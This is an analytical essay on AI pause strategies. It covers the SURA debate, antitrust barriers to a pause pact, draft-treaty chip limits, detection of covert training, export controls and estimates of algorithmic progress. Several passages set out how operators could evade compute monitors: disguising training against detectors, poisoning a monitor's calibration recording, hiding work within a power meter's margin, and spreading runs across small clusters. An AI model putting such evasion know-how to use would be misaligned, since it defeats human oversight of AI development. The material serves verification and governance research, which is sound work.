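A dispute in the autumn of 2026 concerned the same choice for companies. The blogger Scott Alexander coined the name SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness") for a position he thought was becoming too popular among people worried about AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, under which companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect others to race on, their employees should quit whatever their role, and countries should restrict AI without waiting for each other. Alexander adds that SURA includes no plan for what happens if the race continues.

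*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies work out among themselves. His objection is about what happens if both fail. He calls the effort to win a global pause Plan A and everything else Plan C, so his Plan C covers much more than Greenblatt's.

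Alexander thinks Plan A is the best option but will probably fail, and that a large share of the good outcomes would come through Plan C. In Plan C, the careful companies build powerful AI as far ahead of the others as they can, use their lead to make it safe, and release it at the last moment before a careless rival overtakes them. Plan C can't be carried out if the careful companies have already stopped and their best safety researchers have quit.

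The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander picked the weakest version of the idea. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It moves the people involved to alignment and to improving its products instead of dismissing them. If others don't pause in response, the company resumes training.

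Irving also thinks that a pause is much easier to define when a company stops alone, because it can describe the pause in terms of its own teams and projects instead of agreeing on a definition with competitors. It can then offer to adapt the definition so that others can join. For a pause at imitators, this would avoid much of the difficulty of drawing a line, because a company knows which of its runs use RL even if outsiders don't. But a definition written for one company may not suit any other.

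Alexander and Irving disagree partly because they are discussing different kinds of pause. Alexander attacks a pause in which the company never resumes, so *f* = 1 in the calculation at the start of this section, and the pause is worthwhile only if there is at least a 31% chance that a rival will follow. Irving's pause is temporary, so its *f* is smaller. If a six-week pause gave up half as much as stopping for good, an 18% chance would be enough. Alexander's case against an unlimited pause can therefore be right but give little reason to reject a short one.

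They still disagree about whether a company should wait for a promise from its rivals. Irving argues that persuading a company to agree to stop if others do is no easier than persuading it to stop now, because a conditional promise obliges it to act later on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, which companies tend not to do. Anthropic's experience supports him, since it couldn't decide whether its own models had crossed a threshold and would know much less about a rival's. If each company waits for clear evidence that the others have stopped, all of them may keep building even though they would all prefer to stop.

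Irving's pause only partly avoids this problem, since the company still has to judge whether others have followed before it decides to resume. A fixed end date, published criteria, and evaluators inside the other companies would help. Alexander's Plan C needs even better information. To release a system at the last possible moment, a company has to know how close its rivals are, including their unreleased models. If it waits too long, a careless rival may release first, and if it releases too early, it gives up time it could have spent on safety.

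Plan C also requires a lead long enough to use for safety work. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month. If so, the careful company would give up the chance to stop now and get only a few weeks of safety work later, when the AI is more dangerous. Racing to build the lead might also make rivals race harder.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the reasoning itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He compares Plan C with openly domineering plans for the US to win the AI race. He writes that their tone is very different but both rest on the argument that powerful AI is dangerous and the good side should therefore hurry to build it first. The objection has force because several companies can each believe that they are the careful one, and if all of them follow Plan C, they produce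 the race that each says it is trying to survive.

Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause may well fail and considers this Alexander's strongest point. But he argues that although Plan C would collapse if every careful developer left, one person's resignation or one company's limited pause might raise the alarm while doing the plan little harm. He expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C on balance, although he isn't certain.

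It isn't known whether other companies would follow one that paused. Competitors copied Anthropic's first safety framework within months, and Amodei says they often copy responsible practices once job candidates start choosing Anthropic because of them. But a company gives up far less by adopting such practices than by stopping its main research. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a company that is behind may also see the leader's pause as its best chance to overtake. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small trial of Irving's idea, but it doesn't end until January, and rivals might not treat a delay in one stage of training as an invitation to stop.

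On balance, Irving makes the stronger case for a short pause with a clear way back, as long as the company can absorb the lost time. But Alexander's objection is more convincing if the company would be giving up frontier work for good while others continue. Neither step would hold successors back for years unless other companies joined.

### Would a pact be legal?

If the leading US companies all paused, none would have to worry about losing a two-month lead to another. Their lead over Chinese companies would then determine how long they could wait, which would be about 14 months at an enmity of 0.5. That is within the one to two years that Amodei hopes for, but far short of the many years that Lifland thinks necessary.

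Competition law might bar the companies from making such a pact. It exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and a pact not to build better products appears to be an agreement of that kind. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination that would help most are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

In the US, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and plain limits on output, without asking whether they had good effects. They judge others by weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. Companies that agreed to pause would argue for the second approach, but they might still lose, because the main benefit of their agreement would be to safety rather than competition.

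The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, and argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favor of competition. The case for a pact among AI companies also rests on the idea that competition makes a product dangerous. The companies could point to a much larger danger, but they would be asking a court to accept the same kind of argument.

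The European Union's rules are more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and lists agreements that limit or control "technical development" as an example. It exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, as long as they restrict no more than necessary and don't eliminate competition. That last condition would be hard to meet if a pact stopped all the leading developers.

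A unilateral pause raises none of these problems, because a company may decide alone to build less. Several companies may do so at the same time, if each decides independently. Conditional offers are riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts. On a call with analysts, Valassis had publicly described how it would raise prices if its competitor cooperated. The agency treated this as an invitation to collude, although the competitor never agreed. A chief executive who announces "we will stop if you stop" makes an offer of the same form, even if the motive is very different.

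Companies have safer ways to work together. US law generally protects them when they jointly ask the government for legislation, even if it would reduce competition. Shared testing methods, incident reports and standards for evaluators are also much easier to defend than a limit on what anyone may build. These measures would make a pause easier to verify but wouldn't create one.

Companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on the pause itself, in which the department would state whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. A favorable letter would reduce the risk from the federal government, but private parties could still sue and, if they won, collect three times their losses. Congress could remove that risk by exempting the pact from competition law, or by ordering the companies to pause, in which case they would not need an agreement.

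## Tracking and limiting computing chips

Even a lawful pact would bind only the companies that signed it, and each would want to know what the others were doing with their computers. Most proposals for checking on signatories, and for stopping developers who never signed, rely on *compute governance*, which means controlling AI development by tracking, limiting or inspecting the chips it needs.

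Chips can't be copied like software, and frontier developers need a great many of them. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Only a few companies can make these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips use, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors who watched those companies would see most of the world's new AI chips.

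Besides watching the factories, authorities have to find the chips that already exist, gather them at sites that inspectors can visit, and check what people run on them.

### The limits in one draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works out these steps in detail. It measures groups of chips in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

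| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Training a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods |
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a declared site | Banned |

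Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the last rule would affect few hobbyists. The ban on large training runs is much stricter. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit, and OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 40 times the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. They set the limit low partly because nobody knows what amount of training would be dangerous. Other proposals are far more permissive. Koopmanschap and Barten found four that set a ban, two of them at 10²⁷ FLOP.

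The draft treaty would let people keep using any model that existed before it, including those with public weights. It would also limit how much developers could change those models.

A pause at human-level imitators would need different limits from the draft's, which, like any limits based on training compute, treat imitation learning and RL alike. Training a model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, so a developer with 10²⁴ FLOP could train a 100-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 trillion tokens. In 2025, models trained with well over 10²⁴ FLOP were not yet human-level in every area, so a good imitator would probably need a higher limit, while RL would need a lower one.

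The approval procedure could handle this distinction fairly well. Before a run of more than 10²² FLOP, the developer would hand over its training code and data. On-site inspectors from the US and China would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and each would have to agree to the run in writing. The list could include text prediction and leave out RL.

That works for runs a developer declares. A developer that cheats would hide its RL, either on chips nobody knows about or on chips that are supposedly just running an imitator.

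### Finding the chips

The longer a cheat is willing to wait, the fewer chips it needs. Under the draft treaty's assumptions, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second during training, so *n* chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 10⁹/*n* seconds. The last column below gives Koopmanschap and Barten's view of how easily outsiders could find a site whose owner doesn't try to hide it.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding the site |
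|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Usually possible, mainly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Hard, because it resembles other commercial buildings |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Very hard, because it fits in a 12-meter container |

The change at around 10,000 chips comes from cooling. A site of that size uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which look odd on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same equipment as a hotel or a hospital. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches satellite images for data centers. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

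Sales records help trace chips that satellites can't see. Of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them, although it matched only 15% to a particular building. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

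An owner who tries to hide a site is more likely to succeed than the table suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. Even the lower end would be a serious problem, because a site with 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in just under four months, more than it took to train most of the Claude models of 2026.

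Governments could also learn about a secret data center from the engineers, electricians and suppliers it needs, any of whom might report it. The draft treaty would protect whistleblowers and allow inspections based on suspicion. It also suggests inspecting aluminum smelters, which use about as much power as data centers, to check that no one is hiding chips in them.

### Tracking new chips and gathering them together

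New chips are much easier to control than old ones. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through packaging and testing to its installation at a declared site. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips and update their registers every 90 days. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so nobody could report chips as scrap and then repair them. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

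Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking and limiting chips could work today, because a secret factory could not make frontier chips. If they are right, a cheater would never have more chips than it hid at the start. AI chips usually last only a few years, so the danger from hidden chips would be greatest early in a pause and then shrink, unless algorithms improved enough to make up for the chips that wore out.

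Under the draft, large data centers could stay where they are and keep their private owners, but would have inspectors on site. Owners of smaller clusters would move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do. Countries would have 120 days to make these changes. That looks optimistic, because according to the draft's own appendix, authorities wouldn't finish registering the 16-chip clusters until the second year.

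A developer might try to stay within the 16-chip limit by spreading its work across many clusters. Sixty-three clusters of 16 H100s, about 1,000 chips in total, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days if they worked together as efficiently as a single site. In practice they would take longer, because chips training a model together have to exchange large amounts of data and ordinary internet connections are slow. The draft also counts clusters as one if their owner links them to work together, and it would restrict research into training over many sites. But inspectors wouldn't be monitoring any of these clusters, and would still have to discover that they were working together.

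### How RL looks from outside

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what people are using them for. When a company runs a finished model, the chips process a user's request and then generate an answer one piece at a time, without changing the model's weights. In pretraining, thousands of chips each process some text, calculate how to adjust the weights, exchange results and start again, often about once a second.

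Most of the computing in reinforcement learning (RL) goes to running the model. The model generates many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and a smaller amount of computing then adjusts the weights. *Jet-RL* (2026) describes generating the attempts as the most computationally demanding part of the process, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that it takes most of the time. The system in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) had up to 1,920 chips for training and 8,576 for generating attempts, so more than four-fifths of its chips were doing roughly the same work as chips that serve customers. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, with a small group of machines for training and a larger one for generation.

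The software is often the same too, but *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) points out differences in how people use it. Customers send requests at unpredictable times and want quick answers. An RL developer has a batch of tasks ready at the start, cares mainly about when the last one finishes, and often gives the model the same tasks again later. An inspector might notice these patterns, but a company using thousands of imitators for research could also send requests in large batches, so the patterns would justify little more than a closer look.

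### What researchers have tested

Several groups tried to identify training from outside the software in 2026. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Their program told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They then ran five rounds in which one side disguised its training and the other improved the detector. In the last round, the disguising side had a copy of the previous detector and could train only at moments when that detector did not flag it. The improved detector caught between 43% and 87% of these disguises when they were new to it.

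An operator who controls the hardware that produces the readings could fake them instead of disguising the work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping their own probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They could distinguish training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, largely because power use dips briefly when a chip updates the model's weights. Their best disguise trained only a small set of values and mixed these updates with ordinary use of the model. It lowered detection to 48–88%, depending on the model, but adding a rule that looked specifically for the dip raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28–69%.

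Another approach uses a monitor that learns what permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one chip that switched between running a model and secretly training one. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the recording used to set up the monitor, the monitor learns to accept training. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level made one kind of hidden training invisible, without causing extra alarms that might have warned the inspectors.

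Inspectors may not be able to put a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead simulates a single meter on a whole building. During training, power use rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange results, and a method borrowed from sonar tracks this rhythm. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. An operator could blur the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each round, but the method still detected at least 87% of these runs within a day. In small real training runs, the disguise required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. Other machinery with a similar power cycle can also set off the detector.

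Together, these results are encouraging for a limit on pretraining, which a pause at imitators would mostly allow. They are much less informative about RL. No experiment's listed training runs include RL, and a detector's success on pretraining doesn't carry over to chips that only generate attempts and never update weights.

The smaller group of chips that does the updating is a better target. Beam's 1,920 training chips would be far above the 16-chip limit, so they would have to be at a monitored site. The simulated building meter could still detect a training run that used only 20% of the power going to AI work, which is close to the share of chips that Beam's system uses for training. But chips that wait for new attempts between updates may not keep a steady rhythm, and the simulation didn't include that case.

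Inspectors could also check whether a model's weights have changed. A company that is only running an approved imitator has no reason to alter its weights, whereas after every update, RL systems like Mellum2's send new weights to the chips that generate attempts. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved weights and check at random times that the weights in use still match it. A company could evade this check by having the approved model generate thousands of attempts, saving the good ones and training a different copy on them elsewhere. The site generating the attempts would pass every check, so inspectors would have to find the site doing the training.

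The rule would also need tightening. The draft treaty's definition of a training run includes RL, but doesn't specify whether generating the model's attempts counts towards the FLOP limit. If it doesn't, the limit would cover less than a fifth of the chips in a system like Beam's.

### How much work a power meter can miss

Inspectors could give up on identifying each kind of work and instead check that a site did no more computing than it declared. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), examines whether a power meter is good enough for this. The energy a site uses is roughly

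energy = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead.

The meter shows only the total energy used. The energy per operation varies with the numbers being multiplied, the precision of the arithmetic and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work, each of which could take from 1 to 1.4 units of energy. If it does the work using 1 unit of energy each, it can spend another 40 on something else, and the total will still be consistent with its declaration.

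Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips showed that an operator could hide extra work equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity. In the worst case, the researchers couldn't rule out 116%, because hidden work can use a faster number format than declared work. The bound falls to 5.9% if inspectors have much more help, including the ability to rerun the declared work under the same conditions.

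If the same 5.9% applied to a site with 100,000 H100s, inspectors couldn't rule out hidden work equal to the output of 5,900 chips. That many chips could reach the draft treaty's 10²⁴ limit in about two days. A power meter is therefore a useful check, but an agreement couldn't depend on it alone.

### Checks built into the chips

A chip that securely reported its own activity would solve many of these problems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that such mechanisms could directly inspect the code and data on a chip, so inspectors wouldn't have to guess from outside. It also warns of severe, unsolved problems in securing the hardware against its owner. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), H100s already have counters for FLOP and for data moving between chips, and engineers could adapt these counters to enforce a license. Nobody has a working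 prototype of the more ambitious designs.

The draft treaty relies on an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and it estimates that fitting them to existing chips would take another one to two. Until then, inspectors would have to work on site, using tamper-proof cameras and several kinds of measurement at once. A cheat would have to fool all of them, which is harder than fooling any one.

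If inspectors still couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the draft would require the owner to switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a reliable last resort, and it probably is for a treaty that aims only to prevent superintelligence. But it has a significant drawback in a pause that is supposed to let people use imitators, because it would also shut down any imitators running on those chips.

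None of these measurements would reveal what an imitator was working on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that a chip's activity would look very similar whether the same model was answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. This is good for privacy, and might persuade companies and armies to accept monitoring. But it also means that a pause at imitators would need separate controls on how people use them.

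### The controls that already exist

No country has a system like the one in the draft treaty. The US does restrict exports of advanced chips, mainly to slow China down, and it changed the rules several times in 2026. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a change in January, when the government began reviewing sales of certain chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming against them. Among other conditions, exporters could sell China at most half as much processing power as they shipped to US customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Buyers also had to screen the people who would use the chips remotely.

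In May, officials confirmed that exporters need a license to supply chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Chinese developers could still rent chips in foreign data centers owned by others. A rule that took effect on November 19 addressed this by requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

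Congress has been considering similar measures. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. In early December, The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were also weighing stricter chip controls in the annual defense bill.

Location checks could make such rules easier to enforce. A trusted server would send a chip a message, and the chip would reply with a signature that only it could produce. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds would show that the chip was less than 1,500 kilometers away. H100s already have secure components that could support such a check. But an owner could refuse to install the necessary update, and Scher and colleagues doubt that the security of current chips would hold up against a government. Location checks seem more useful against smugglers than against a state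 hiding its own project.

### Slowing China and stopping everyone

The evidence that export controls have limited China's computing power is fairly strong. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes one of China's largest data centers, a $6.4 billion (approximate cost) site in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's own chips and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI estimated in November that this was only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

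The gap in new chips is even wider. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-speed memory for its chips as Huawei in 2026, and expects that to fall to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per unit of memory grows from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Multiplied together, these figures imply that Nvidia would produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2028, down from roughly 200 times in 2026. Sales of American chips to China could quickly reduce China's disadvantage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

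Some developers expect to feel the effects soon. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot thinks the time between its major releases would double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips abroad. Moonshot has an interest in how people see the rule, so its estimate is weaker evidence than an actual delay would be.

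DeepSeek's experience suggests that the controls affect training more than running models. An older report, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, found that DeepSeek still ran its models mostly on Western chips and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. By December 2026, TechNode reported, DeepSeek was using Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips for a substantial part of one model's live traffic. Training may take longer to move to Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* says Chinese developers prefer Western chips for training because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable, and expects this to continue for at least a few years.

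This difference could matter a good deal for a pause at imitators, since RL consists largely of running a model. A Chinese developer might generate the model's attempts on Huawei chips and save its scarce Nvidia chips for updating the weights. If so, a shortage of good training chips would hold back pretraining more than RL.

Having fewer chips also doesn't keep a country below a dangerous threshold. At the speeds the draft treaty assumes, Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half hours and 10²⁶ in about two weeks. Huawei's software problems would probably make the real times longer. Even so, Horinger would be thousands of times larger than the clusters the draft would leave unmonitored, though it is small compared with Colossus 2.

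Export controls can still help a cautious leader. If they doubled the US lead over China from seven months to 14, then at an enmity of 0.5 the US could pause for up to 28 months instead of 14. This helps only if American companies use the time to pause. The controls don't limit what those companies build, and they don't change the gap of about two months between them.

The controls could also make a later agreement harder to verify. They give China a strong reason to build its own supply of chips and chipmaking machines, and the less it relies on foreign suppliers, the less inspectors will learn by watching TSMC and ASML. Under the draft treaty, by contrast, only countries that joined could buy chips and run existing models under supervision. That would give China a reason to let inspectors in, whereas under today's rules it would face the same restrictions whether or not it held back stronger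 AI.

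## Restricting research on stronger systems

Better model designs, training procedures and data, together called *algorithmic progress*, reduce the computing needed for a given capability, which makes a limit on chips less effective. If this progress continues during a pause, a cluster too small for inspectors to notice could eventually train a stronger system. Some proposals therefore restrict research as well as chips.

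### How a chip limit decays

Suppose that a certain capability takes *C* FLOP of training today, and that this cost falls by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years it is *C*/*g*ᵗ. A hidden cluster that can do *c* FLOP a year can afford the training once the cost has fallen to *c*, which happens after

*t* = ln(*C*/*c*)/ln(*g*) years.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would leave 16 H100s unmonitored. At 40% of full speed, they do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year. If *g*, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, is 3, a capability that requires 10²⁴ FLOP today comes within their reach after about 1.5 years, and one that requires 10²⁷ FLOP after about 7.8 years. If *g* is 10, the 10²⁷ FLOP capability comes within reach after only 3.7 years.

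At *g* = 3, having ten times as many chips shortens the wait by only 2.1 years. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s may be too small for anyone to rule out, but its operators would still have to wait 1.9 years for the 10²⁷ capability.

To stop the waits from shrinking, inspectors would have to divide the chip limit by *g* every year. A limit of 16 chips would become about five after one year and less than one after three. The draft treaty warns that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. It says that monitoring them may not be possible and would be wrong.

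The calculation assumes that *g* stays constant and is the same for 16 chips as for 100,000. It also assumes that the cluster's owner gets every new method, whether from published papers, theft or the owner's own work. It leaves out the computing needed for experiments and the time needed for the final training run, which would take up to a year after the wait. The draft treaty assumes that chips run about two and a half times as fast as they do in this calculation, and using its figure would shorten each wait at *g* = 3 by about ten months.

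Someone who starts from an existing model may not have to wait. The draft treaty would ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further, but 16 H100s can perform that much computation in six months with today's methods. This gap is serious for a pause at human-level imitators because they are a good starting point for RL. Nobody knows whether 10²³ FLOP of RL would be enough to turn one into a successor.

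### How fast methods improve

The draft treaty takes its figure of 3 from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023, and fitted an equation that predicts how well a model does from its size, its training data and its publication date. From the effect of the date, they estimated that the computing needed for the same result halved about every eight months, which makes *g* about 2.8. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time is five to 14 months, which gives a range for *g* of 1.8 to 5.3.

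If the compute needed halves every eight months or so, it falls by a factor of about 22,000 over nine years. Ho and colleagues never directly observed a reduction that large. Models grew while methods improved, so the two effects are hard to separate. They also caution that their work is not compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations from a small model and measured how much more computing it then needed. Even after adding other studies' estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold saving in computing.

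They then trained models of several sizes and found that much of the rest might have come from the switch, after 2017, from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, the LSTM needed about eight times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extending this trend to the computing budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the computing needed has fallen by a factor of 3,360 since 2012, or 2.1 a year. Most of this saving appears only in large training runs.

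A hidden project with 16 H100s would probably gain more from better methods than the results for tiny models suggest. The saving of less than 100 times applies to training runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, which 16 H100s finish in a fraction of a second. They could finish a run at the 2023 level, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, in 24 days. That cluster is large by the standards of this study, so 2.1 is a better guess for its *g* than the much lower rate for tiny models.

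The size of a training run could still matter above that level. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that saves 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If real methods behave like this, a hidden cluster would gain less from them than a company gains on its largest runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a ceiling set by the available computing power. A hidden project that couldn't get more chips would stop improving once it reached that ceiling, however good its methods became.

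A chip limit might also slow research. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the largest computing budgets grew about fourfold a year over the period they studied, and that this growth may have driven much of the apparent progress in algorithms. Some methods look unimpressive in small tests, so researchers who can't run large ones may never discover how good they are. An estimate of *g* based on years when computing grew rapidly could therefore be too high to apply during a pause.

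But averages hide sudden jumps. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, and cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352 at 2023 budgets. At *g* = 3, that equals more than five years of ordinary progress. Ho and colleagues estimate a factor of only about seven, or nearly two years of progress. Even the smaller jump would leave governments little time to adjust a chip limit. The draft treaty also raises the concern that a completely different approach to AI could need far fewer chips, which this formula can't predict.

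Better data may matter more than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and text collections of different years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, they found that data improvements from 2019 to 2025 reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and model improvements reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The combined reduction is a factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year. A research ban that covered algorithms but not data would miss much of this progress. Patel and Han add that better data may help large models less, and that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible. Those improvements would be of little use to someone with 16 chips.

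The newest evidence on *g* comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which published the figures behind the sevenfold acceleration in pretraining loss that Cotra and Denain calculated. Loss also falls when a company uses more computing, so the acceleration doesn't mean that *g* is seven times higher.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's base models had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account. If it is right, the recent rate won't last. But Pachocki expects a burst of new training methods as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries, according to Lorica. Until companies publish how much computing went into each model, *g* = 10 is a reasonable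 stress test but not an estimate.

The table applies these rates to 16 H100s.

| Basis for *g* | *g* | Wait for a 10²⁴ capability | Wait for a 10²⁷ capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 | 2.7 years | 14 years |
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9 | 2.5 years | 13 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, growing budgets | 2.1 | 2.2 years | 11 years |
| The draft treaty's figure | 3 | 1.5 years | 7.8 years |
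| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 | 1.0 year | 5.1 years |
| Stress test | 10 | 0.7 years | 3.7 years |

At every rate in the table, the 10²⁴ capability comes within reach in less than three years. The disagreement about *g* matters much more for capabilities that need more compute, where the pause would last about four years or more than ten, depending on the rate.

All of these estimates describe pretraining, which a pause at imitators would allow. The resources RL requires matter more for building a successor, and there is less evidence about them. Ho and colleagues cite a 2021 study of RL programs that played video games and controlled simulated robots. The number of attempts these programs needed halved every five to 18 months. That range is similar to the pretraining estimates, but it comes from much simpler tasks than the ones developers use to train language models.

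### What inspectors would look for

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check that nobody is doing forbidden research, but leaves open exactly what they should forbid. The draft treaty, which Scher helped write, targets research that advances general AI capabilities or makes the treaty harder to verify, such as ways to train one model across many scattered sites.

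A pause at human-level imitators would need a rule for which research to restrict. Banning research on RL and long-term planning would match the pause's purpose. Research on imitation would also need some limits, because better pretraining gives everyone a better base model, which makes a successor cheaper to build.

Scher considers three kinds of violator. The first is a government with a secret project, competent security and perhaps hidden data centers. The second is an established company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, that inspectors already know about and that generally obeys the law. The third is a rogue academic or small group, perhaps ideologically motivated, that would probably progress slowly or by finding a new approach.

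He lists 28 mechanisms for dealing with them, in four groups.

| Group | Mechanisms | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, international search warrants | Someone has to leak or arouse suspicion |
| Declared organizations | 12 | Resident auditors, AI review of code, review of papers before publication | Secret projects don't declare themselves |
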